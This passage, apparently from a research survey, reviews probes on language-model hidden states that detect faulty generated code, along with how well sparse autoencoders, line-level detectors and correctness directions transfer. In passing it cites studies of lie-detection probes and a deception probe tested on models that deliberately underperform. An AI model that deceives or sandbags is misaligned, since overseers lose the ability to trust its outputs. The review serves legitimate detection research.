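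Sparse autoencoders can lose information even under ideal conditions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial hidden states whose true features are known. Plain probes recovered those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of sparse autoencoder.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a more recent comparison, used the same model and layer for both kinds of probe. It trained them on 1,000 examples of lying and tested them on four different kinds of lie. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the original states and 0.48 on sparse features. Neither transferred, so the test can't show which is better when transfer works, but using the autoencoder didn't fix the failure.

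### Cases where sparse features did help

The clearest positive result comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire built a detector for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. For privacy reasons, it could train only on artificial messages. Probes on sparse features generalized much better to real messages than probes on the original hidden states, and Rakuten put the sparse-feature probes into use. A smaller language model trained specifically for the task did as well as those probes on one measure of recall and better on another.

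Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. The detector classified single tokens rather than whole texts, its autoencoder had fewer features relative to the size of the hidden state, and much of the data was in Japanese. On English data alone, sparse features had no advantage even before the change of data. PtTrust shares some of these conditions, since it scores single positions, uses a compact encoding and is tested on data unlike its labelled examples. The negative results above are therefore weaker evidence against PtTrust than one would expect from their number.

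*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) likewise reports that sparse features did better than a vision model's original output on unfamiliar images. One suggested reason is that the autoencoder was first trained on ImageNet, the image collection used for the classification task. PtTrust's autoencoder was similarly trained on code, while Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose autoencoders released by others.

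Some apparent advantages of sparse features disappear with a better baseline. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that sparse features outperformed a plain probe at tasks such as detecting toxic text. However, their sparse features combined information from every token, while the plain probe used only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both kinds of probe use all the tokens, the share of data sets on which sparse features did better fell from about 20% to 9%. Gallifant and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on English had an F1 15–20% lower in other human languages than classifiers trained on those languages.

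### Which information survives the compression

Discarding misleading information can help a probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe to detect deception in role-play and tested it on other kinds of deception. They split the hidden states into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. On reports about insider trading, a probe on the full states had an AUROC of 0.706, while one restricted to about 15 well-chosen components reached 0.929. The restricted probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

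The probe's performance depended on the choice of components. Yoo and Skapars had used labels from the target data to find the ones that worked well. When they instead kept the same number of components but chose those with the most variation, the probe did far worse on the two harder tests. Having a language model read descriptions of the components and pick those likely to generalise recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on a test where models deliberately underperformed.

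An autoencoder trained only to rebuild hidden states has a similar limitation. It reduces its loss most by preserving whatever varies most, which in code may be indentation, line length or the type of statement. Tahimic and Cheng found a related problem when they used a general-purpose sparse autoencoder to predict whether Python programs would be correct. Their best features had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The feature for correct code responded to formatting, so it classified many tidy but wrong programs as correct.

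PtTrust's contrastive loss is meant to prevent this, because it rewards features that change when a bug appears. This loss is also the part of the method that differs most from the autoencoders in the negative studies. PtTrust may therefore outperform the plain probe mainly because it trains on pairs of correct and buggy code, while the sparse autoencoder may contribute little or even reduce accuracy. Training a plain probe on the same pairs would test this explanation.

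Even well-chosen features may fail on unfamiliar faults. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of known concepts. In one example, the training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Plain probes and sparse autoencoders can both fail on the missing pair when a model represents more concepts than its states have dimensions. A fault in a new project could pose the same problem if it combines a familiar kind of mistake with a library or structure that never appeared with that mistake in the training data.

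## What have other line-level detectors based on internal states shown?

PtTrust compresses a model's hidden states before scoring each line, whereas Klassert trained ordinary classifiers on the uncompressed states. Huang and colleagues tested PtTrust on editing, translation and repair, where the model starts from existing code. The models Klassert studied wrote whole programs from a description.

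### Labelling lines by repairing them

The line-level experiments use two models, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. Each wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Klassert then labelled the lines in four steps:

1. Run the benchmark's tests to find the programs that fail.
2. Ask a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, to repair each failing program with as few edits as possible. Accept the first of up to four attempts that passes the tests.
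3. Align the tokens of the two versions. Tokens without a match in the repaired program count as wrong, except for whitespace and comments. Where the repair only inserts code, the next line counts as wrong.
4. Mark a line as faulty if it contains at least one wrong token.

Huang and colleagues created part of PtTrust's training data by deleting or swapping lines in correct programs. Klassert decided against this easier method because a model's states may look different when it processes an artificial mistake than when it makes one of its own. In support, the thesis cites earlier research on summaries and dialogue, where probes trained on inserted errors were less accurate on errors the models had made themselves, and vice versa. Moving those probes between tasks also reduced their accuracy significantly.

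The labels matched the bug's location in nearly 90% of 100 manually checked samples. But Nemotron could not repair 1,928 of Qwen3-Coder's 3,963 failing programs or 893 of GPT-OSS-20B's 1,504, so these programs have no line labels. The results therefore cover only the kinds of fault that Nemotron could repair, and the unrepaired programs may contain more fundamental mistakes.

### Correct and incorrect programs together

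Klassert scored lines in three ways, all using states from the model's final layer. The first scores every token with XGBoost, a large set of decision trees, and gives the line its highest token score. The second applies XGBoost only to the state of the line's last token that isn't whitespace or a newline. The third uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes the line's states in order.

The table shows results for the two XGBoost methods on data with both correct and incorrect programs. The "small bugs" version leaves out programs with more than three faulty lines. The last column is the F1 of a rule that flags every line, calculated from the share of faulty lines.

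| Data | Faulty lines | AUROC | F1 | F1 if every line is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, small bugs | 1.21% | 0.73 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, small bugs | 0.27% | 0.73–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder, all repaired programs | 13.5% | 0.76 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, all repaired programs | 1.40% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.03 |

A detector with an F1 of 0.06 is of little use to a developer. If it found half of the faults in 10,000 lines with 121 faulty ones, it would flag about 1,900 lines. Changing the cut-off helped only slightly, and the largest gain in F1 was from 0.26 to 0.32, for Qwen3-Coder on all repaired programs. The LSTM raised F1 in three of the four data sets but had a higher AUROC than the single-state method only for GPT-OSS-20B.

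The better-looking AUROC values don't show how well a probe finds the faulty line within a program. They compare lines from different programs, so a probe can score well by recognising which programs are wrong. Klassert's best whole-program probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.90 on the same benchmark. If it worked equally well on the small-bug data, where about one program in eight is wrong, giving every line its program's score would produce a line-level AUROC above 0.8, higher than either line-level method's, without locating any faults.

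### Programs already known to be wrong

Ranking the lines within each failing program is a fairer test of localisation. Klassert trained and tested new probes only on incorrect programs and counted a hit if at least one faulty line was among the top K.

| Model | Ranking | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Highest token score | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Last code token | 56.7% | 73.6% |
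| Qwen3-Coder | Random | 37.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Highest token score | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Last code token | 34.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 19.4% | 38.4% |

Both methods clearly beat random ranking, which is good evidence that the states contain information about where a fault is. The best-known figure, Qwen3-Coder's 81% hit rate, is only about 22 percentage points above chance, because three random lines include a faulty one 59% of the time. Its failing programs average about 25 lines, and the repairs changed roughly ten of those lines. GPT-OSS-20B has a lower hit rate but a larger gain over chance, about 33 percentage points.

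The GPT-OSS-20B result is based on little data. Its published rates correspond to a test set of 79 programs, compared with 344 for Qwen3-Coder. Several of the 79 may also be answers to the same problem, in which case they aren't independent evidence.

F1 also rose, to as much as 0.65 for Qwen3-Coder. Klassert attributes this to the more balanced data. The balance also makes a high F1 easier to reach, since flagging every line would now score about 0.59.

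With the states of all tokens, the detector ranked a faulty line in the top three for 24 more Qwen3-Coder programs than with one state per line. This gives some support to Klassert's objection that PtTrust discards useful information by keeping only newline states, but the test is indirect because the single state came from the last code token, not the newline.

Klassert also compares the 81% with PtTrust's best Top-3 score on EditEval, 64.1%, and calls the new result substantially higher, but advises caution because the benchmarks and protocols differ. The measures also differ, since PtTrust's hit rate reflects how much of the faulty code the top lines capture, not whether they include any of it. We therefore can't tell from these two numbers which detector is better.

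None of these line-level tests involves transfer. Klassert kept all ten answers to a problem in the same part of the data, so the test problems were new. But each probe was trained and tested on code from the same model, in the same programming language and from the same benchmark. The thesis tests transfer only for predictions about whole programs.

### Reading another model's code

A detector can also take its hidden states from a second model that reads the finished code, so it can check programs from models whose internals are not public. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used a small "supervisor" model to read programs generated by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

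Their aim was to give each line a trustworthy probability. If a detector gives 100 lines a 30% chance of needing an edit, about 30 of them should turn out to need one. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if a patch edits the line, 0 if not). The Brier skill score compares the result with always predicting the base rate p:

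skill = (p(1 − p) − Brier score) / p(1 − p).

If patches edit 20% of lines, always predicting 0.2 gives a Brier score of 0.16. The supervisor's probes had a skill of about 0.2 for lines, which would lower the score to 0.128 in this example. This improvement is modest, but Gros and Devanbu note that forecasters in other fields conventionally consider a skill above 0.05 desirable.

Their labels came from minimal patches, much like Klassert's, but stronger models wrote the patches. When those models failed, the researchers could use the benchmark's reference solution instead, and they did so for 84 of the 149 patches to functions that GPT-4o wrote for real GitHub projects. These 84 patches replaced 64% of the tokens on average, compared with 28% for model-written patches. A reference solution may take a different approach, so many of the lines it replaces could have been correct. The labels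 are therefore probably least reliable for the GitHub functions, which are the most realistic code.

Gros and Devanbu also tested whether a probe trained only on code could detect errors in ordinary text. It showed some signs of generalising, provided they rescaled its probabilities for the new data. Such rescaling can use Platt's method, which fits two numbers, a slope and an offset, to labelled examples. With a positive slope, it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The result resembles that for file-level defect predictors, whose rankings often transferred better than their cut-offs. It also means a team would need some labelled examples from the new setting before it could trust the probabilities.

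Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, also had a separate model read the code, but people labelled the faulty lines. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 15,000 answers to 500 Python problems. Twenty annotators, working in pairs with a third person to settle disagreements, found faults in 6,683 of the answers and marked the faulty lines. These labels don't depend on how a model repaired a program, which is an advantage over the other data sets.

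For their detector, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a small code model to recognise faulty programs. They then use a probe to try to rebuild each program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, from the model's hidden states. They assume that the parts the probe rebuilds correctly are the ones that influenced the model's classification. Each correctly rebuilt part adds one point to every token in it, or 1.5 points for control structures such as loops and "if" statements. A line's score is the sum of its tokens' points.

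With the best code model, GraphCodeBERT, a faulty line ranked first in 42.5% of programs, and at least one ranked in the top three in 61.5%. But the scoring rule gives long lines and control structures higher scores by design. Guo and colleagues had found that these features make a strong, simple baseline for human-written code, and Jia and colleagues report no comparison with ranking by length. The advantage over random order also shrinks further down the ranking. The top 1% of the code contained 5.3% of the faulty lines, but finding 20% of them required reading 15.5% of the code, compared with about 20% in random order.

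Training and test data came from the same six generating models, so the experiment doesn't test the detector on answers from any other model. The data split may also have made the test easier. Each problem has 30 answers, and Jia and colleagues don't report keeping them together when they divided the data into training, validation and test sets. If they split the answers at random, the detector would usually have trained on other solutions to the problems in its test set. Jia and colleagues leave other programming languages to future work.

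### Line scores without line labels

In many projects, developers can tell which functions once contained a bug, even if nobody has labelled the faulty lines. Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called Bug Attention Probe on these function-level labels, which are easier to obtain, in *Where's the Bug?*. The detector uses hidden states from Llama 3 models, mostly to find bugs in existing code.

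The probe learns to classify a whole function as buggy or clean, using an attention layer that weights each token's state. The score for line i is the sum of āₜ over its tokens, where āₜ is the weight on token t averaged over the layer's attention heads. Stein and colleagues expect the probe to put the most weight where the bug is, because those tokens are the most useful for classifying the function. DeepLineDP used the same idea with a network trained on labels for whole files. In both cases, a correct line can get a high weight because it provides useful context.

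The detector's top-ranked line was faulty about 35% of the time, averaged over eight data sets in Python, Java and C. A random pick would succeed roughly 5% of the time, given the average function lengths and assuming one faulty line per function. The detector was also nearly twice as accurate as asking GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the bug. Some of the data are artificial examples of security weaknesses, in which the team renamed variables and functions so that the answer couldn't be guessed from the names.

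The training data covered all three languages, so success in each of them isn't evidence of transfer between them. The clearest test of generalisation used 543 bugs added in a later release of Defects4J, none of which were used in training. This tests transfer to new projects only insofar as the added bugs come from projects outside the training set.

Function-level labels are easier to collect than line-level ones, which could also reduce the need for transfer. A team that knows which of its functions once had bugs could train this kind of detector on its own project, but it could rarely use a method that needs every faulty line marked. It would still need enough past bugs. The smaller Defects4J training set had 368 buggy functions, more than many young projects could supply.

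### Which kinds of transfer have line-level tests?

The table adds two earlier detectors, by Rozanov and by Yang and colleagues, that use a language model's states to find bugs in human-written code. A blank cell means the results give no evidence about that change.

PtTrust is the only detector here with line-level results for a model's own output after a change of task or language. The evidence on new projects covers few bugs and comes mostly from human-written code. The last column is empty because Klassert fitted a separate probe to each model and Jia and colleagues pooled all six. To test a detector that reads other models' code, researchers could train it on programs from some models and use it to score programs from another.

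| Detector | Code it checks | New project | New language | New task | New generating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtTrust, Huang and colleagues | The model's own | Defects4J, one pooled average | Java, with line-risk labels only for Python | Editing and translation | |
| Klassert | The model's own | | | | |
| Gros and Devanbu | Other models' | | | Errors in ordinary text, after rescaling | |
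| CoHalLo, Jia and colleagues | Other models' | | | | |
| Bug Attention Probe, Stein and colleagues | Mostly people's | Later Defects4J bugs, if from new projects | | | Not applicable |
| Rozanov | People's | 121 bugs in 12 Python projects | | | Not applicable |
| LLMAO, Yang and colleagues | People's | 226 Java bugs | | | Not applicable |

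## Do probes for whole-program correctness survive a change of benchmark?

Most controlled transfer tests on internal states use whole programs, which are much easier to label than single lines. The results also matter for line-level tools. Klassert proposes a two-stage workflow in which a whole-program probe picks out risky programs and a line-level detector then ranks the lines in them. If the probe fails on new code, the detector will often rank lines in programs that have no fault.

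### A direction for correctness

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones:

1. Take a programming task with one correct and one incorrect solution. Show the model the task with each solution in turn, and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
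2. Subtract one state from the other. After doing this for many tasks, centre the differences around their mean and find the direction along which they vary most (their first principal component).
3. Use other tasks to choose the layer whose direction best tells correct programs from incorrect ones.
4. Score a new program by the dot product of its state with that direction.

In the main test, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used the direction to choose among four programs, only one of which was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They tested Mistral, a general-purpose model, and three code models (Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder), all with seven or eight billion parameters. To measure transfer, they fitted the direction on MBPP+, a set of beginner-level Python exercises, and tested it on the other two benchmarks.

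| Test | Model | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Best method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 51.1% | 47.8% | 28.9% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 54.4% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 50.3% | 25.8% | 24.7% |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 56.3% | 29.5% | 27.3% |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 49.3% | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 60.7% | 39.6% | 36.8% |
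| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 41.4% | 32.2% | 28.9% |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 44.0% | 35.1% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in all eight cases. On BigCodeBench, the loss ranged from 3 points for Mistral to 27 for OpenCoder, and the accuracy of CodeLlama's direction fell close to chance.

The last column shows the best of three methods that need no labels: the average probability of the program's tokens, and two ways of asking the model how confident it is. The direction beat these methods in every row when its labels came from the same benchmark, but when they came from MBPP+, it had a clear lead only for Mistral on BigCodeBench. In the other seven rows the difference was about three points or less, so labels from another benchmark barely helped.

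Part of the loss came from choosing the wrong layer. When the researchers picked whichever layer did best on the test itself, the MBPP+ directions reached 44–59% on BigCodeBench, compared with 55–60% for directions fitted on BigCodeBench. This selection method isn't possible in practice, and picking the best of many layers inflates the scores, but the result suggests that a useful direction often existed and that choosing a layer using MBPP+ labels missed it. Similarly, the cut-offs of file-level defect predictors often failed in a new project even when the ranking was reasonable. In both cases, some labelled examples from the new setting might recover much of the loss.

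### Correctness or style?

In this test, the correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution, and language models wrote the three incorrect ones. The pairs used for fitting were built the same way. A direction could therefore score well by tracking the style of machine-written code, without detecting any faults.

Token probabilities suggest that the difference in style is large on BigCodeBench. The reference solution had the highest average probability of the four programs in 5–6% of tasks, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval the figure was 21–37%, so the reference solutions there look less unusual by this measure.

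Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction ranked them. Since one model wrote all ten, the reference solution's style can't reveal which are correct. With a direction fitted on HumanEval, Mistral's top-ranked program was correct for 41.3% of tasks, compared with 38.0% for a random pick, a difference of four tasks out of 121. The highest possible score was below 100%, because a ranking can't help if all ten programs are wrong. Even so, the improvement over a random pick is much smaller than in the four-way test.

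### Trying 576 set-ups

In their 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked how much these results depend on the way the direction is built. They varied three things:

- The calculation. The direction is either the principal component described above or the average state of correct programs minus the average state of incorrect ones.
- The hidden state. It comes either from the last token or from an average over all the tokens in the response.
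- The prompt. It shows only the task and the program, or also asks the model to consider how correct the code is. For fitting, a further version tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect program.

Three sources of fitting data, two test benchmarks and four models brought the total to 576 combinations. The difference between averages was consistently the best calculation, but no other choice had a consistent winner. The best hidden state depended on the benchmark. With neutral prompts, the average over tokens scored 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64%.

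The table shows four of the set-ups on BigCodeBench, all using the difference between averages. The number before each arrow is the accuracy of a direction fitted on BigCodeBench, and the number after it is for one fitted on MBPP+.

| Set-up | Mistral | CodeLlama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens, neutral prompts | 73.5% → 36.3% | 71.2% → 41.3% | 74.8% → 41.1% |
| Last token, prompts mention correctness | 66.0% → 50.7% | 63.0% → 43.9% | 65.1% → 41.2% |
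| Average over tokens, prompts mention correctness | 64.6% → 60.0% | 64.7% → 42.0% | 67.0% → 34.2% |
| Average over tokens, prompts mention correctness only during fitting | 50.7% → 44.5% | 62.1% → 57.9% | 56.5% → 47.0% |

The set-up with the best in-distribution results, in the top row, lost 30–37 points. The one in the bottom row did much worse in distribution but lost only 4–10 points, and after transfer it beat the top row for all three models. A team that chose its set-up by in-distribution accuracy would have picked a poor one for new data. Kamei and colleagues found something similar for defect predictors, where a model's performance on its own project was almost uncorrelated with how well it transferred. The bottom row's figures probably overstate somewhat how well that set-up transfers, because it stands out only once the transfer results are known.

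Across all set-ups, average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52% to 35% when the fitting data came from MBPP+, and to 22%, slightly below chance, when it came from a small set of tasks that a language model had made up. Average accuracy on HumanEval fell less, from 50% to 43% with MBPP+ and 42% with the made-up tasks. The directions fitted on MBPP+ thus kept a little over a third of the margin over chance on BigCodeBench and nearly three quarters of it on HumanEval.

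In some cases, directions fitted on MBPP+ did better on HumanEval than directions fitted on HumanEval itself. With the last token and neutral prompts, the MBPP+ directions scored 79.1% for Qwen and 71.0% for OpenCoder, compared with 74.5% and 65.4% for the HumanEval directions. For Mistral, the MBPP+ directions did worse, scoring 55.1% compared with 64.6%.

HumanEval is probably the easier target because it resembles MBPP+. Both contain short, self-contained exercises with reference solutions that average six or seven lines, while BigCodeBench solutions average ten lines and call external libraries. The in-distribution baseline on HumanEval may also be weak. The 2025 experiment, whose data the new study largely reuses, fitted one direction on only 15 HumanEval tasks and another on 24 MBPP+ tasks. Some of the apparent gains from transfer may therefore come from the extra examples.

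### Fitting on the bug alone

If differences in style contaminate the direction, one remedy is to fit it on pairs of programs that differ only in the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues made such pairs by making small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or deleting a statement. They kept only the changed programs that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. In a variant, they added versions that a language model had rewritten without removing the bug, for example by renaming variables.

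The new directions distinguished correct programs from damaged copies well, with accuracy on held-out tasks of 83.3% for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. But their accuracy at picking the correct program from the original four candidates was only 19.6% on BigCodeBench, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on ordinary pairs. On HumanEval, it was 47.6%, compared with 52.8%. The rewritten versions made almost no difference.

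The choice of layer again explains part of the failure. Choosing the layer with the original BigCodeBench candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, but even the best possible layer reached only 36.8%.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy and judging an independently written program are different skills. A language model's wrong answer may come from an unsuitable algorithm or a misunderstanding of the task, and neither resembles a swapped operator. Their conclusion supports Klassert's decision not to train on artificial mistakes. It is also a reason for caution about PtTrust, whose autoencoder learned partly from programs with deleted or swapped lines, although its ranking network learned from the models' own errors.

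Another possible explanation is that the original directions worked partly by recognising machine-written code. A direction fitted on the damaged copies can't learn to do this, because the copies have the same style as the reference solutions. Accuracy collapsed on BigCodeBench, where the reference solutions are very unusual for the models, and barely changed on HumanEval, where they aren't. One would expect this pattern if style accounted for much of the original accuracy on BigCodeBench. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

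### Between contest problems and library code

Klassert's transfer tests avoid the problem of style because the same model wrote all the programs a probe sees, correct and incorrect. Each of the four models answered each LiveCodeBench contest problem and BigCodeBench library task ten times. The BigCodeBench tasks came in two prompt formats, Instruct and Fusion, and Fusion closely resembles the LiveCodeBench prompts. The probes were sets of decision trees trained on one benchmark and tested on the other.

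Klassert tried six ways of choosing token states for each transfer and reported the best one. This makes transfer look better than it would be in practice, since a team with no labels from the new benchmark couldn't know which to use. Klassert also calculated the published losses by comparing the best of six in transfer with the best of only four in distribution. The table uses the best of six for both. Each cell gives the AUROC after transfer, followed by the in-distribution AUROC on the same test benchmark.

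| Training → test | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench Instruct | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.73 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench Fusion | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct → LiveCodeBench | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.86 |
| BigCodeBench Fusion → LiveCodeBench | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.86 |

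In the published comparison, one of the 16 transfers, Qwen3-Coder from LiveCodeBench to Fusion, gained 0.006 in accuracy. Against the fairer baseline, that transfer lost 0.017, so all 16 lost accuracy. The largest loss was 0.133.

The losses look smaller on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench partly because the probes' in-distribution AUROC was already closer to chance there. An AUROC that falls from 0.66 to 0.60 has lost more than a third of its margin over chance. Measured this way, the transferred probes kept between half and nine tenths of their in-distribution margin. In the corrected Herbold benchmark, the best cross-project defect predictor likewise lost between almost nothing and half of its margin. The data and tasks are too different for a close comparison, but Klassert's results give no sign that probes on hidden states transfer much better than predictors based on traditional code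 metrics.

Prompt format seems to explain part of the loss. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron's probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when trained on Fusion prompts, which are similar to LiveCodeBench's, and 0.78 when trained on Instruct prompts. Olmo's probe reached 0.81 and 0.74 respectively. The format made little difference for Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so these figures don't show whether a probe's probabilities stay accurate on a new benchmark.

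Klassert also tested a smaller change, within BigCodeBench Instruct. Its tasks fall into seven overlapping domains, such as cryptography, networking and visualisation, according to the libraries they use. Klassert trained each probe on tasks outside one domain and tested it on tasks within that domain. The average shortfall, counting any gain as zero, was at most 0.022 for each model. With gains included, three models lost 0.014–0.020 on average and Nemotron gained 0.022.

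These results are encouraging, but the comparison with the baseline is loose. The baseline AUROC comes from a test set drawn from the whole benchmark, so if the held-out domain's tasks are easier to judge, the comparison can hide a drop in performance caused by the change of domain. Probes tested on small held-out domains also had more training data than the baseline. Those tested on cryptography (5% of tasks) trained on about 76% of the tasks, against 60% for the baseline. Qiu and colleagues' test of line-level defect predictors was stricter because it scored within-project and cross-project models on the same releases.

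### OPENIA and AutoProbe

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, similarly tested a probe called OPENIA, a small neural network whose input is the code model's last-layer state at the last token. They trained it on programs that a model wrote for MBPP, the set of exercises from which MBPP+ derives, and tested it on the same model's HumanEval programs.

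The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier built on CodeT5+, a separate code model that processes only the finished program. The column for the more common outcome is calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect programs.

| Model that wrote the code | OPENIA | CodeT5+ | Always the more common outcome | Share correct, MBPP → HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 43% → 53% |
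| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 63% → 79% |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 42% → 39% |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 42% → 41% |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% → 73% |

OPENIA's accuracy was 0.73–0.79 on new tasks from MBPP, its training benchmark. It fell to 0.56–0.69 on HumanEval, where OPENIA did worse for two of the five models than a rule that calls every program correct. Both of those models had a much higher share of correct programs on HumanEval than on MBPP, so a cut-off learned on MBPP may have rejected too many correct programs, even if OPENIA's ranking of the programs was still useful.

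Bui and colleagues blame the drop on differences between the two benchmarks' prompts, which affect hidden states. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72. They say classifiers that process only the finished code avoid this problem. But the CodeT5+ classifier, which never processes the prompts, also did worse on HumanEval than on new tasks from its training benchmark. The losses ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 and occurred for all five models, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

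The team also asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, whether each program was correct. Without any training on these labels, it was right for 93–97% of the HumanEval programs. HumanEval is so widely published that the model's training data may have included the solutions. In the tests on new tasks from the same benchmark, o4-mini's accuracy was only 75–86%, about the same as OPENIA's. The probe's main advantage is speed, because it takes less than a millisecond per program once the hidden states are available.

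*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the transfer from MBPP to HumanEval with states from different layers and tokens. The last token worked best for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, and the last token of the code itself worked best for Code Llama. For Magicoder, the probe on the last token reached an F1 of 0.69 at the final layer, 40% higher than at the first layer. For DeepSeek Coder, the choice of layer made little difference.

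Their method, AutoProbe, therefore learns which states to use. It takes states from several layers and four positions (the first and last tokens of the response and of the code), weights them with an attention mechanism, and passes the weighted combination to a classifier. This avoids choosing a layer by hand for every model, but it may not help on a new benchmark, because the weights still come from the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues' results suggest that the most useful layer and token can change with the benchmark even when the model stays the same.

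### Predicting failure before any code exists

The tests by Klassert and by Bui and colleagues avoid one shortcut, but they mix programs written for different tasks, so a probe can still do well by detecting which tasks are hard for the model. The tests in which a direction is used to choose among several programs for one task don't have this weakness, because the task's difficulty is the same for all of them.

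In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and recorded its state at the last token of each prompt, before it generated any code. A linear probe on this state predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.955.

Harder problems tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe might only be measuring length. To check, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the state's 2,560 numbers from the length of the prompt, and subtracted the prediction. If h is one of these numbers and n is the number of tokens in the prompt, the probe then receives

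h′ = h − (a + bn),

where a and b come from the training tasks only. The AUROC fell only to 0.940. A classifier that knew nothing but the prompt's length reached 0.720, and more flexible models based on length did no better. (Another version of the paper, titled *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives the lower figures cited earlier, but the probe's lead over length alone is about 0.2 in both versions.)

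Length is therefore not the main explanation, but it is only a rough measure of difficulty. The probe may respond to the type of problem or to how familiar the problem is. The probe can't be detecting a bug, because there is no program yet. A stricter check would compare the probe with LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels, or test it separately within each difficulty level.

Klassert's results also suggest that expected difficulty accounts for much of the signal. On LiveCodeBench, probes that used only the first token of the response had AUROCs of 0.78–0.86, compared with 0.85–0.90 for the last token of the code. Most of the margin over chance was therefore present before the model had written the program. The improvement at the last token may come from the code itself.

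Knowing that a task is hard helps reviewers decide which programs to check, but it doesn't help a line-level detector, because every line of a program belongs to the same task. A whole-program probe could therefore transfer well to a new benchmark without showing that information about individual faults transfers too. Di Cicco's experiment doesn't test transfer, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on the difficulty of contest problems would work on library code.

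A test could control for both style and difficulty by having the probe rank several programs that one model wrote for the same task, taken from a benchmark the probe was not trained on. Klassert's data has ten answers per problem and could be used for this.

### Truthfulness probes outside code

Researchers who probe models for truthfulness also disagree about transfer, and Ribeiro and colleagues summarise the debate. A 2024 study reported a nearly universal boundary between true and false statements in a model's hidden states. Work from 2025 found that truthfulness directions generalise unevenly when statements are logically transformed, and a 2026 study argued that truthfulness is a matter of degree and has no single boundary.

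Results from the transfer tests on related concepts described earlier vary just as widely. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent was almost perfect, while Moustafa and colleagues' probe for lying did no better than guessing.

Correctness probes for code fall between these extremes when transferred, with AUROCs of 0.58–0.84 in Klassert's experiments. Code has an advantage here because tests give more objective labels than human judgements of truth or deception. Better labels make a drop in performance easier to measure, but a probe can still learn the style of a reference solution or the difficulty of a task.

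## Do fault signals carry over to other languages, weakness types and real projects?

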